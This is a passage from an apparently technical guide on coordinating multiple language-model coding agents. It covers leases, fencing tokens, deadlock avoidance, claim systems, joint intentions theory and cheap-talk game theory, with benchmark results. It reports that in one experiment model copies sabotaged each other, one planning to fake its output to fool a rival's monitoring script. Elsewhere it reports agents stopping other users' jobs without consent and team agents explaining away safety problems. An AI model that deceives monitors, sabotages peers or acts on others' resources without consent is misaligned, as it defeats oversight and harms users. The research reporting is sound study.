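But the claim on the bug itself still lasts as long as the work, and an agent may crash before it finishes. The usual solution is a *lease*, a claim that expires unless the holder renews it. Without an expiry, a client that crashes could hold a lock forever (Kleppmann, 2016).

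The program that runs the agent should renew the lease, since Carlini found that Claude "can't tell time" and would spend hours running tests. If the program renews a ten-minute lease after every step, a crashed agent blocks its bug for at most ten minutes. The program would also keep renewing the lease of an agent that is working but making no progress, so the team needs a limit on the total time an agent can hold a bug. In *AI agent collisions*, Hall (2026) suggests that when an agent exceeds its lease, someone should review its progress and either renew the lease or split the task.

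Leases create a new problem, because an agent may not notice that its own lease has run out. Suppose A holds the configuration file under a ten-minute lease and starts a test run that takes fifteen. After ten minutes, the lease expires and B claims the file, changes it and moves on. When A's tests finish, A writes its own version and erases B's change. Kleppmann describes the same fault in ordinary programs, which can pause for a long time to clear unused memory, and notes that the database HBase used to have it. Agents pause far more often than ordinary programs, because of long tests, slow replies or usage limits.

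A could check its lease just before writing, but the lease could still expire between the check and the write. *Fencing tokens* avoid this. Every new lease comes with a number higher than the last, and whatever guards the resource refuses any write with a lower number than it has already seen:

1. A receives the lease on the configuration file with token 7.
2. A's lease expires during the test run.
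3. B receives the lease with token 8 and changes the file.
4. A tries to write with token 7, and the guard refuses because it has already seen token 8.

The documentation of Hazelcast, a system for sharing data between computers, uses the same sequence to illustrate its locks. But something has to check the numbers. A plain file on a disk accepts writes from anyone, so the builder has to either route all writes through a program that checks them or check when merging.

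### Agents that wait for each other

Some tasks require an agent to hold two claims at once. Suppose A has claimed the configuration file and needs the test server, while B has claimed the test server and needs the configuration file. If each waits for the other, neither can continue, which is called a *deadlock*. With leases, the deadlock would end when one of the claims expired, but the agent that held it would lose the claim and perhaps its work.

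The standard way to prevent this deadlock is to have every agent claim resources in a fixed order. If every agent must claim the configuration file before the test server, B can't hold the server while it waits for the file. This works for any number of resources if they are numbered and every agent claims them in ascending order. An agent then waits only for a resource with a higher number than any it holds. A circle of waiting agents can't form, because the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first one.

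Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested language models on the classic version of this problem, the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the left at the same moment, nobody can eat. The models were GPT-5.2 and others of its generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari used it to compare rules:

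| Set-up, with all five acting at once | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Instructions with a fixed grabbing order, no messages | 0% |

One round of messages failed for much the same reason that A and B collided over bug 4. The agents all announced at once, and none could adjust before acting. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of runs, so a large part of the problem was that identical models made identical choices.

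In the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This rule added one paragraph to the instructions, and the philosophers ate more often than with three rounds of messages, which took four to five times as many model calls. Even with three rounds, the philosophers did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time. The deadlock percentages somewhat overstate how often agents were permanently stuck, because Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and no philosopher had two, although a philosopher could still have put one down.

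A fixed order is harder to follow in coding, where an agent finds out what it needs as it goes. If B holds the test server and then discovers that it needs the configuration file, it has to give up the server, claim the file and claim the server again. Agents can avoid this only if they know in advance which resources they will need.

### Checking at the moment of writing

A team can also let agents work without claims and check for conflicts when they write. Databases have long used both approaches. Under strict locking, a program locks everything it reads or changes until it has finished. Under the *optimistic* approach, the program works without locks, and at the end the database checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program starts again.

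*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that both are expensive for language-model agents. In one of its examples, agent A must repair three online services that are running a faulty version. Agent B must set up a trial copy of one of them that runs the same version as the original. B reads the version after 4.5 seconds and creates the copy at 6.1 seconds. A repairs the three services at 8.2 seconds, but it listed the services before the copy existed, so the copy keeps the faulty version. A and B never change the same thing, so claims on changes alone would not have prevented this. One of them would also have needed a claim on what it had read.

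Lyu and colleagues ran this example and nine other pairs of tasks, all chosen so that the agents would interfere, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Time in the example | Average speed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5 | about 1 |
| Locks until finished | 53.1 s | 1.04 | – |
| Check at the end, start again if needed | 63.7 s | 0.93 | 1.83 |
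| Notify and repair | 32.8 s | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13% of trials. With locks, deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial, because agents read widely before they act and each soon holds a lock on something the other needs to change. Checking for conflicts at the end forced an agent to start again 0.95 times per trial, losing all its work each time (about 32 seconds in the example).

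The last row is the researchers' own system, which ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which judges whether the change matters and repairs only what depended on it. In the example, B needed a single command to correct the copy's version. In five of the 100 trials, an agent wrongly judged a notice irrelevant. The tests involved two agents and short tasks, and the system has to know what every tool reads and changes, so the results don't establish how well it would work for long coding jobs.

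Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, keep the optimistic check but make failure much cheaper. In their system, STORM, all agents work in one shared copy of the code, and every file has a version number that goes up with each change. STORM records the version of each file that an agent reads. It accepts a write only if

$$v_g^{\text{seen}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ that the agent has read}$$

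Otherwise, STORM rejects only that write and sends back the file's current content, what has changed in it, and a list of other files that are out of date. The agent keeps its context and tries again. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

In the shop, this would catch the change of units only if A makes it before B finishes the refund page. STORM then rejects B's page because B has read the old configuration file, and B learns about the new unit. If B finishes the page first, STORM accepts A's change because A hasn't read the page. The page then waits more than eight hours for the payment service.

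Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose code had been removed, with a manager that divided the missing code among up to four agents. The table gives the average share of each library's tests that passed:

| Model | One agent | Separate copies, merged later | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

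STORM beat separate copies with every model, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. It came out ahead with all three models in the total number of tests passed, which depends mostly on a few large libraries. The single agent also had a much smaller budget. With Claude, it spent about $66 on the whole set, while STORM spent $292. On the libraries with the most dependencies between files, Claude passed 70.9% with STORM, 59.5% alone and 36.3% with separate copies.

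The version check accounts for only part of this. Agents in STORM also write a one-line comment above every block they change, stating its purpose. Without the comments, Claude's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, only 4.5 points above a single agent. The check stops an agent from writing based on old files, and the comments let it see what its teammates are trying to do.

The check also has gaps. An agent that edits a file through a shell command bypasses it. The check can needlessly reject an edit when two agents are working on different functions in the same file, so a file that everyone uses becomes a bottleneck.

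Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reliably undone, so they need to be checked beforehand. *CoAct*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets agents freely use tools that only read or calculate, and they write what they find to a shared memory. Before any action that changes the shared environment, the agents choose together which one to carry out. This did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and free discussion on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and customer service tasks. Adding agents or using a stronger model didn't always improve the results.

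Coding agents with separate working copies keep their edits private until the merge, so they would need such a joint decision only for merges, restarts of the test server and anything that reaches a customer.

### Claims that can grow

Claims can reserve more than a bug, and STORM's rejections come only after an agent has done the work. Claim Plane, the system that gave *Claim Plane* its title, tries to catch collisions between edits before anyone makes them. Before coding starts, each agent (or a planner on its behalf) files a declaration. It names the exact version of the code that the agent starts from, the files or line ranges it will use, and whether it will read, write, extend, delete or rename each one. Every entry is one of two kinds:

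- *Committed* entries are edits that the agent will make, and they reserve the lines or files at once.
- *Contingent* entries are edits that the agent may turn out to need, and they reserve nothing yet.

In the shop, A could commit to `checkout.py`, `payment_client.py` and the timeout line in the configuration file, and list `orders.py` as contingent. B could commit to the refund page and list all the payment settings as contingent.

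An ordinary program, with no language model in it, decides whether work on a new declaration *I* may start alongside the set Γ of declarations already active:

$$\text{Admit}(I \mid \Gamma) \iff \bigl(\forall J \in \Gamma:\ \text{SafePair}(I,J)\bigr) \wedge \text{Acyclic}(\Gamma \cup \{I\})$$

SafePair holds if the two declarations have no unresolved conflict. Acyclic means that the agents' dependencies don't form a circle, as they would if A needed B's result and B needed A's. The program runs the whole check in a single database transaction, so two agents can't both pass it at the same moment.

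The program can also admit a declaration conditionally. Two agents may edit the same file if their line ranges don't overlap, and a later check confirms that each stayed within its range. An agent that relies on an interface another agent is changing may proceed, but it becomes out of date if the interface changes again. If two agents want to write the same lines, one waits for the other. If the program can't tell whether two declarations conflict, it refuses the new one.

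When an agent first tries to make a contingent edit, the program has to *promote* the entry. Suppose that B wants to change the timeout line:

1. The program looks for a contingent entry in B's declaration that covers the line. If it finds none, it refuses the edit.
2. It narrows the entry from "all payment settings" to that one line.
3. It drafts a new version of B's declaration in which the line is committed.
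4. It applies the admission rule to the new version. If the rule allows it, B may make the edit. Otherwise, the old declaration stands and the program refuses.

Here the program refuses, because A has already committed to the line.

Claim Plane enforces these rules by sending every edit through a trusted program that checks the agent's declaration, lease and fencing token. After each edit, the program records a fingerprint of the whole project, and it allows the next edit only if the fingerprint still matches. An edit that bypassed the program would therefore stop all further work on that copy of the project.

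### Predicting one's own edits

In a follow-up study from August 2026, *Claim Plane* tested this on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. Half were pairs that the benchmark labels as conflicting and half were "clean". DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one declaration for each of the 60 features. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash then wrote the code, three times for every pair under each of four arrangements, which makes 360 runs:

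| Arrangement | Both features work | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs | Runs done in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no claims | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Static: everything declared counts as committed | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Dynamic: committed and contingent entries | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always in sequence | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

The static version had more than twice the success rate of uncoordinated agents, and the whole gain came from the conflicting pairs. But it put the agents in sequence in 87 of 90 runs, including 42 of the 45 runs on clean pairs, which is why its success rate was identical to that of strict sequence. The declarations also raised the average cost of a run to 9.2 cents, including its share of the planning, compared with 2.5 cents in plain sequence. On these tasks, a rule that agents take turns would work just as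 well.

The static version was so cautious because the planner's declarations were broad. In the earlier pilot, Claim Plane's planner listed many places that an agent might edit, to avoid missing any. If each of these places counts as reserved, almost any two declarations for the same library overlap.

The dynamic version was meant to solve this, and its first decisions were much better. It ran the agents in sequence in 30 of 45 runs on conflicting pairs but in only 6 of 45 on clean ones. However, 46 of its 90 runs ended early because the program blocked an edit that the agent's declaration didn't cover. On conflicting pairs, the dynamic version still succeeded five times as often as uncoordinated agents. On clean pairs, it did far worse, because 25 runs were blocked even though the edits probably didn't conflict with another agent's work. Of the 44 runs that weren't blocked, 20 (45%) succeeded,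 which is close to the rate for strict sequence, though those runs may have been easier.

In 45 of the 46 blocked runs, the agent was editing a declared file, but outside the declared lines. In 15 of these, the edit was within ten lines of a declared range, and in the other 30 it was further away. So the planner mostly knew which files the work would touch, but often didn't know where in them. This is plausible, since a new option may need an extra import at the top of the file and a change to some function that nobody had thought about. The planner would have to write most of the feature to know all the lines in advance.

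Even the good result for files is probably too optimistic, because the study gave the agents starting context taken from the places that the benchmark's own solutions change. Real teams don't have that information. On the other hand, one model wrote the declarations before another began coding, and nobody could revise them afterwards. An agent that reads the code first and then declares its own edits might do better, but the study doesn't test that.

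The estimates are also imprecise, because the 30 pairs come from only seven tasks in three Python projects. The static version's advantage of 26.7 points over uncoordinated agents could be from about 10 to 60 points. The study made its model calls one at a time, so it did not measure how much time working in parallel actually saves.

A team that claims whole files would avoid nearly all of these blocks, but agents would wait for each other whenever they needed the same file. In the shop, three of the ten fixes change the configuration file, so agents working on them would have to take turns. Claims on lines let them work at once but will often turn out too narrow, so agents must be able to extend their claims as they work. *Claim Plane* proposes sorting unexpected edits into kinds, such as a small local extension, a newly discovered dependency or an unauthorised change, and running the admission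 check again for the legitimate ones. A simpler rule would be to grant any extension that doesn't overlap another agent's claim. That would probably have let most of the 25 blocked runs on clean pairs continue. If the extension does overlap, Hall advises the agent to stop and ask.

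## Keeping to announced plans and deciding when to believe them

An agent's claim on a bug or file keeps other agents off it, but doesn't ensure that the agent will do what it announced. Suppose agent A announces that it will switch the payment timeout from seconds to milliseconds, and agent B writes the refund page to match. A then finds that the fault lies with the payment company and drops the bug. The setting stays at 30 seconds, but B's page reads it as 30 milliseconds, so every refund times out. A was right to drop the bug but should have told B. Khatua and colleagues blamed broken promises for about a third of the failed runs they read.

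### What an announcer owes its team

The standard account of this duty is joint intentions theory. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that agents who act as a team rather than separately accept some overhead, and in return can divide the work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

Levesque and colleagues give the formal definition after showing why a simpler one fails. Under the simpler definition, two agents share a goal if both hold it, and both know this, until both know that the goal is achieved or hopeless. If A privately learns that the goal is hopeless, A drops it. The agents then stop sharing the goal before B knows it is hopeless, which the definition rules out. Letting either agent quit as soon as it is unsure of the other also fails, because any doubt would then end the agreement.

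Levesque and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker than a goal. A has a *weak goal* to get a bug fixed if one of these holds:

- A doesn't believe that the bug is fixed, and wants it fixed.
- A believes that the bug is fixed, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- A believes that nobody will ever fix the bug, and wants that to be mutually believed.

(A and B mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other does, and so on.) A and B have a *joint commitment* to fix the bug, for some reason such as a customer's complaint, if three conditions hold:

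1. They mutually believe that the bug isn't fixed yet.
2. They mutually believe that both want it fixed.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the bug is fixed, that it can't be fixed, or that the reason has gone.

So when A discovers that the payment company is at fault, its commitment to fix the bug becomes a commitment to let B know, which lasts until B does know. B must not stop work just because it suspects that A has given up. B may therefore waste some time on a doomed task while A's message is on its way. Levesque and colleagues defend this rule because B can count on A to tell it when the work is futile, and because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would fall apart. They also conclude that a member has to be ready to *show* the others that the goal is met, which they think is why contracts usually name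 concrete deliverables.

A coding agent may crash or run out of budget before it can tell anyone. Levesque and colleagues allow the reason for a commitment to include an expiry date, which would end the commitment without a message, much as a lease ends a claim. Agents also can't reach strict mutual belief over a channel that can lose messages, because the last acknowledgement might have been lost. For the shop, a shared list that the program inserts into every agent's context is close enough to mutual belief.

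### The promise and the rule for dropping it

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings argued that theories like this one mix commitments with conventions, which a designer should keep apart. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule about when an agent must reconsider a pledge and what it must do then. This is a broader use of "convention" than for rules like "lowest number goes first", so "dropping rule" is clearer here. Jennings's example is the dropping rule in Cohen and Levesque's theory of individual intention, under which an agent reconsiders when its goal is achieved, becomes hopeless or no longer has a reason behind it.

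If the rule for dropping a task is separate from the meaning of a promise, a builder can change the rule without changing the meaning. In the shop, an agent fixing the checkout might have to keep working until it succeeds or proves that it can't, while an agent tidying old code might drop its task for anything urgent. Both would still have to tell the other agents when they stopped. Cohen and Levesque's logic, by contrast, can't describe an agent that keeps pursuing a goal it thinks is impossible.

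Jennings claims that every coordination mechanism reduces to commitments and rules for when to drop them. That is hard to test, because with some effort one can describe nearly anything in these terms. The distinction between commitments and dropping rules is useful even if the claim is false, because instructions to agents often tell them to announce what they will do but not when they may abandon it.

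### A team that reasons about telling

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) described software that implemented joint intentions. Tambe had been building simulated helicopter pilots for military training, in companies of up to eight, with hand-written rules for who tells whom what. As the teams and missions grew, the rules failed in unforeseen ways, and adding a rule after each failure didn't prevent new ones. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, and the company planned a needless detour around it. A commander ended an engagement and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report.

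Tambe's replacement, STEAM, consists of about 300 general rules that contain nothing specific to helicopters. Tambe used it for the attack company, for a larger transport mission and for simulated football. It works roughly like this:

1. One agent asks the team to take on a joint action. From then on, it must tell the others if it finds the action done, impossible or irrelevant, and must resend the request if it didn't get through.
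2. The others confirm or refuse. The joint commitment exists only if all of them confirm.
3. Each agent keeps its own copy of what the team mutually believes, and may change it only as part of a joint action.
4. An agent that finds the action finished tells the team and adds whatever later steps depend on. The scouts, for example, report the enemy's position along with the news that they have finished scouting.
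5. Agents keep track of whether their teammates can still do their parts. If one can't, the team commits jointly to replanning and someone else may take over the role.

The last step covers the crashed scout, which could not have told anyone anything.

Taken literally, joint intentions theory has agents report every private discovery that ends a joint action. Tambe's agents instead weigh the cost and risk of a message against the confusion that silence might cause. A simple version for the shop is to send a message if

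$$p \cdot L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that a teammate will go wrong without it, *L* is what the mistake would cost and *c* is the cost of the message. On the earlier assumptions (four agents with 50 steps to go), a 100-token message costs the team about 2,800 tokens. If B would have to redo 40,000 tokens of work on the refund page, A should write whenever the chance of that is above 7%. A change in the order in which A runs its tests never comes near this threshold. The weak point is *p*, because A can't see what B is doing in its own working copy. It is safer to have agents always report changes to interface decisions and to use the rule for everything else.

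### Reaffirming, amending and withdrawing

Together, the theory and STEAM suggest a procedure that a builder could put into agents' instructions:

1. **Ask before depending on someone.** If A's fix works only if B also does something, A asks B and waits for a confirmation. An unanswered request is not a commitment.
2. **Reaffirm** when the expected finish passes, or before a long test run during which A will be silent. A gives a new estimate.
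3. **Amend** before making an edit that departs from the announcement. A names the old decision as well as the new one, since the old one may still be in B's context.
4. **Withdraw** when the bug turns out to be fixed already, impossible to fix or no longer worth fixing. A lists each interface decision that lapses ("payment_timeout stays in seconds") and posts this before it releases its claim, so that no one picks up the bug without knowing why A dropped it.
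5. **Make sure it arrived.** Any agent that relied on the earlier announcement acknowledges the new one, and A repeats the message if nobody does.

B works in a separate copy of the code, so it can check A's messages only if A attaches something that B can use from there:

| A's message | What A attaches | What B can do |
|---|---|---|
| The function takes a new input | Its signature, the line of code with its name and inputs | Compare it with its own calls |
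| The timeout line has changed | The diff (lines removed and added) and the identifier of the uploaded version | Fetch that version and look |
| Bug 4 is fixed | The test command, its output and the version tested | Run the same test |
| Bug 4 can't be fixed here | The payment company's error reply | Send the same request |

A diff shows that the change exists and a test result shows that it passes that test, so neither can replace the other. A line number alone doesn't help B if A hasn't uploaded the code. Pasting 300 tokens of evidence into a message would use about 8,400 tokens across the team. The identifier of an uploaded version takes perhaps 20 tokens, or 560 across the team, and B can fetch the rest if it needs it.

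### Why a shared goal makes talk credible

B can't check an announcement about the future this way, because there is nothing to test yet. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it neither lowers the sender's payoff nor binds the sender. They have worked out when a listener should still believe such a message.

A and B each choose between the login bug and the checkout bug. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

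| | B takes login | B takes checkout |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes login** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A takes checkout** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The economist Joseph Farrell argued in *Communication, Coordination and Nash Equilibrium* (1988) that an announcement is credible if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. For example, if agent A announces that it will take the login bug and agent B believes this, B takes the checkout bug, and A then does best by taking the login bug as announced.

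Robert Aumann, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), objected with a version of the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that A and B now work for different customers, whose shops share their payment code and one test server. Each agent can join in rewriting the payment code or patch its own shop. A rewrite needs both agents. An agent that patches does slightly better if the other one is busy rewriting, because it has the test server to itself. With Aumann's numbers, the payoffs are:

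| | B rewrites | B patches |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewrites** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A patches** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A announces that it will rewrite. The announcement passes Farrell's test, because if B believes it and rewrites too, A gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But if A planned to patch, it would still want B to rewrite, since it would then get 8 instead of 7. A would therefore make the same announcement whatever it planned, so B learns nothing from it. This can't happen with the two bugs, because if A planned to take checkout, it would lose by telling B that it was taking login.

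B should rewrite only if it is more than 87.5% sure that A will rewrite too. If A rewrites with probability *p*, B expects 9*p* from rewriting and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from patching, and the first is larger only when *p* is above 7/8. The agents in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers tests did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, so with a partner that reliable, B should patch.

Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), accepted the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talking to do a good deal to help people hunt the stag. It is an empirical question whether language models behave more like those people or like Aumann's players.

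If two agents care only about the same result, they get the same payoff in every cell of the table, and A never gains by misleading B about its plan. Most coding teams are meant to work this way, so the concern there is mistakes and neglect. If the agents have separate interests, a builder can change the payoffs. For example, an agent that patches while the other rewrites could be allowed to use the test server only half the time, which might lower its payoff from 8 to 6. A would then prefer that B patch too if A planned to patch, so B could again learn something from A's announcement. A could also support its announcement by uploading the first part of its rewrite before B has to choose.

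An agent deciding whether to believe another's announced plan should prefer evidence that the other can't fake. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to port the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They sabotaged each other. One copy of Opus 4.6, which was writing the Rust version, planned to make its program report "typescript" when a rival's monitoring script checked what it was. Newer models reached truces more often, and Mythos 5 did so in 98% of its runs.

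### Separate agents for separate users

Most agents with separate interests will be assistants whose users need the same thing, not saboteurs. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this case in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, simulated users make requests that all draw on one limited resource. In one, four researchers want to run jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

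The study compares a single agent that serves all the users with a team in which each user has their own agent, and the agents either can or cannot send messages. Each request is easy for current models, so differences should come from coordination. The table gives the averages for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages | Most effective fix |
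|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for research jobs | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Merge queue before a software release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | A stated priority order, and a lead that cuts the last item: 97 / 97 |
| Calendar of a full clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 | Strict booking instructions: 95 / 92 |
| Group food order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | No checkout while messages are unread, plus notes on the order and acknowledgements |

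With the budget, agents without messages did far worse still, reaching 7% and 2%. Messages didn't solve the problem, partly because many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents started, stopped or changed at least one job, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole difference. Other agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about 4 to 7 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, so a builder who looks only at the group's score would miss the problem.

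Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but the largest teams didn't. It made little difference whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice, which suggests that the teams needed someone to set priorities more than they needed someone with authority over the jobs. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar for safety checks. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems in the whole system, and more likely to ignore them or explain them away. Appointing a safety lead or having a coordinator write a safety specification reliably helped, but having agents critique each other's work or talk in a group chat did not.

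In the merge queue, four users wanted changes merged before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all of them. Here, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the priority order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that knew the order and were told to drop the last change. The single agent had to infer the order from the users' requests, so comparing its lower score with the 97% isn't quite fair.

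In the clinic, the calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine patient's appointment to another time. The gap between the team and the single agent was widest when the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's team then succeeded 56.9% of the time, against 92.6% for the single agent. With all the facts in one call, the figures were 92.8% and 96.8%. Missing information explains only part of the gap. When Opus 5's team failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action 57% of the time but still hadn't booked the patient. Its agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

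Messages didn't help there either. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without messages could still read shared patient notes, which apparently worked better. The instructions that closed the gap told agents never to pass an urgent patient on to an alternative, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call.

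The group orders are the closest match to A and B's trouble with the timeout. One user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the run succeeds if the final order follows it. In 94 to 99% of runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context before it ordered in only 47 to 67% of runs, because new messages arrive only between steps. The agent followed the request in 56 to 68% of the runs where it had seen it, and in 19 to 36% of the runs where it had not.

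Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs under different rules:

| Rule | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout blocked until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on the lines of the order and acknowledgements from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

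Giving one lead agent sole power to order didn't help, because the lead could also order before reading. The notes and acknowledgements in the last row may have slightly improved on the block alone, but the difference could be chance. The block is a few lines of ordinary code, and a coding team could apply the same rule to merges. It doesn't make agents believe or respect what they read, as the 56 to 68% figure shows. The agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. The study doesn't establish that these claims caused failures, and Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unfounded, without a check against human judgement. Still, an agent that believes every message from a teammate will sometimes act on a made-up claim.

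### One unreliable informant

Anthropic tested how well models cope with a source that lies. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. It depends on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter, and nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The listener can detect the liar because the reports overlap, so the liar's will eventually contradict honest ones.

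Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. But the lying scout followed a script, and a teammate that adapted its lies to what the listener could check would be harder to catch.

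More suspicion would not help in every case, as Anthropic's companion experiment shows. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were spread among individual members. The group could choose correctly only if an agent spoke up against the apparent consensus and the others believed it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that discounts information only one teammate reports would do well in the first experiment but badly in this one.

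A lone report is easier to accept if it comes with evidence, which is another reason for A to attach the payment company's error reply. When there is no evidence yet, B can rely on A's record of keeping promises. The program that runs the team could log every announcement and whether the merged code matched it. If an agent has kept *k* of *n* promises, a standard estimate of the chance that it keeps the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An agent that has kept nine of ten scores 10/12, or 83%, which is too low for B to join the rewrite in the stag hunt. One that has kept all of its first seven scores 8/9, or 89%, which is just enough. Agents usually start each session afresh, so it makes sense to keep the record by model and set-up. It also makes sense to count promises about interfaces separately from promises to finish on time, because an agent may be good at keeping one kind and poor at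 keeping the other.

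## Working out a collaborator's goal from its actions

An agent's record of keeping promises is useful only when the agent makes promises. If agent A belongs to another company and shares no channel with agent B, or hasn't posted anything for an hour, B has to infer A's goal from its actions. Most research on this kind of inference predates language-model agents and was tested in mazes, simulated kitchens and planning puzzles. Language models may or may not make these inferences well, but the calculations in this research show what an observer has to know to make them.

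### Planning run backwards

Goal inference looks for the goal that best explains an agent's actions. It is the reverse of planning, which looks for actions that reach a given goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a calculation to explain how people understand each other's movements.

B begins with a list of goals that A might have and a prior probability *P*(*g*) for each. It then watches A take actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ in situations $s_1$ to $s_t$. Bayes' rule gives

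$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\ \propto\ P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(a_i\mid s_i,g)$$

B multiplies each goal's prior by the chance that an agent with that goal would have taken each observed action. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To get those chances, Baker and colleagues assume that agents choose cheaper routes more often:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a')}}$$

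Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the total cost of reaching the goal if A takes action *a* now and then continues efficiently. The parameter *β* sets how reliably A picks the lowest-cost action. When *β* is 0, A acts at random, and when it is very high, A almost never takes a detour.

Suppose A stands in the middle of a corridor with a task at each end, and can step left or right. A step the wrong way adds two steps to the journey, one out and one back. With *β* = 1, an agent heading for the left-hand task steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and an agent heading for the right-hand task steps left 12% of the time. If B initially thinks both tasks equally likely, seeing A step left once raises its probability for the left-hand task to 88%. A second step left raises it to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%.

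| What B has seen | Left task, *β* = 1 | Left task, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One step left | 88% | 73% |
| Two steps left | 98% | 88% |
| One step left, one step right | 50% | 50% |

Each step to the left multiplies the odds by e^(2*β*), which is 7.4 in the first column and 2.7 in the second. If *β* were 0.1, B would need ten steps to become as sure as it is after one step when *β* is 1.

Baker and colleagues compared such calculations with human judgement. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused them partway and asked how likely each goal was. The fixed-goal version above had a correlation of 0.82 with the average answers, while a version that let the dot change its goal after any step reached 0.97. If A takes two steps left and then two steps right, the steps cancel out in the fixed-goal version and B is back at 50%. If B instead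 assumes that A has a 10% chance of switching to the other task after each step, recent steps count for more, and B gives the task on the right a probability of 89%.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. A route that an agent doesn't take is therefore also evidence about its goal, but only for an observer who knows that the route exists.

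A much simpler rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, did nearly as well as the best version, with a correlation of 0.96. It went wrong mainly when the latest step fitted two goals and earlier steps had favoured one of them. A builder whose agents work in clearly separate places may not need anything more complex.
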